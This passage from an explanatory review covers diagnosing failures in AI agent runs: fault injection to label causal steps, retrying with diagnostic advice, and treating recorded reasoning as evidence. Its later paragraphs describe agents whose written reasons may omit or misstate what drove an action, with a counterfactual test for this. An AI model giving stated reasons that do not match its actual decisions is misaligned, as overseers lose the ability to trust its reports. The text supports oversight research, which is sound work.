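Jin and colleagues report that another method, AgenTracer, creates its training labels through replay and *fault injection*, in which researchers insert an error into a run. If a previously successful run then fails, they can label the step they changed as the cause. These labels are more reliable, but an inserted error may be easier to notice than one the agent would make itself.

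Qi and colleagues tested whether diagnoses are useful by turning each one into advice and having the agent attempt the same task again. Success rose by 10.8% on average. This improvement matters more to a developer than whether a diagnosis matches a label. But the advice might have helped even when it named the wrong step, for instance by reminding the agent of a requirement it had overlooked.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

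Many logs also contain the reasoning that an agent wrote before each action. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) treat such logs as a record of how the agent made its decisions and note that many failures are visible only there. For example, an agent may give the right answer for a bad reason, or call the wrong tool after misreading an instruction, and neither would be clear from the final result alone.

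Error labels rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, annotators assigned 61% of the critical errors in customer-service runs and 57% of those in coding runs to the agent's reasoning, rather than to its planning, actions, observations or checks. An annotator can see where a false statement first appears in the log, but this doesn't establish that the statement caused the next action, because the agent might have done the same thing after writing something else.

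In Zheng and colleagues' study, the small models' internal states contained information about the faulty step that did not appear in their answers. The models were reading other agents' logs rather than explaining their own actions, so the study doesn't measure how honest or complete an agent's reasoning is. But if a model's answer can omit such information, its written reasons may also omit something that influenced an action, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

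Recorded reasoning can affect a run even if it doesn't accurately describe how the agent made its decision, because many agents receive their earlier text as part of the input for the next step. If an agent writes that a flight costs $200 when the tool returned $2,000, later steps may use the wrong price. FALAT leaves the intermediate reasoning out of its description of the task because later steps can be perfectly consistent with a false statement and look sensible to anyone who accepts it.

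Engineers can test both roles. To find out whether a written statement affected later steps, they can correct it and let the agent continue, much as DoVer does with plans and instructions. To test a stated reason, they can change the fact it refers to. Suppose an airline agent writes that it is cancelling a ticket because the customer booked it that morning. The engineers can change the customer's message so that the booking was a week ago and rerun the step several times. If the agent still cancels just as often, the booking time did not determine its decision, even though the agent gave it as the reason.
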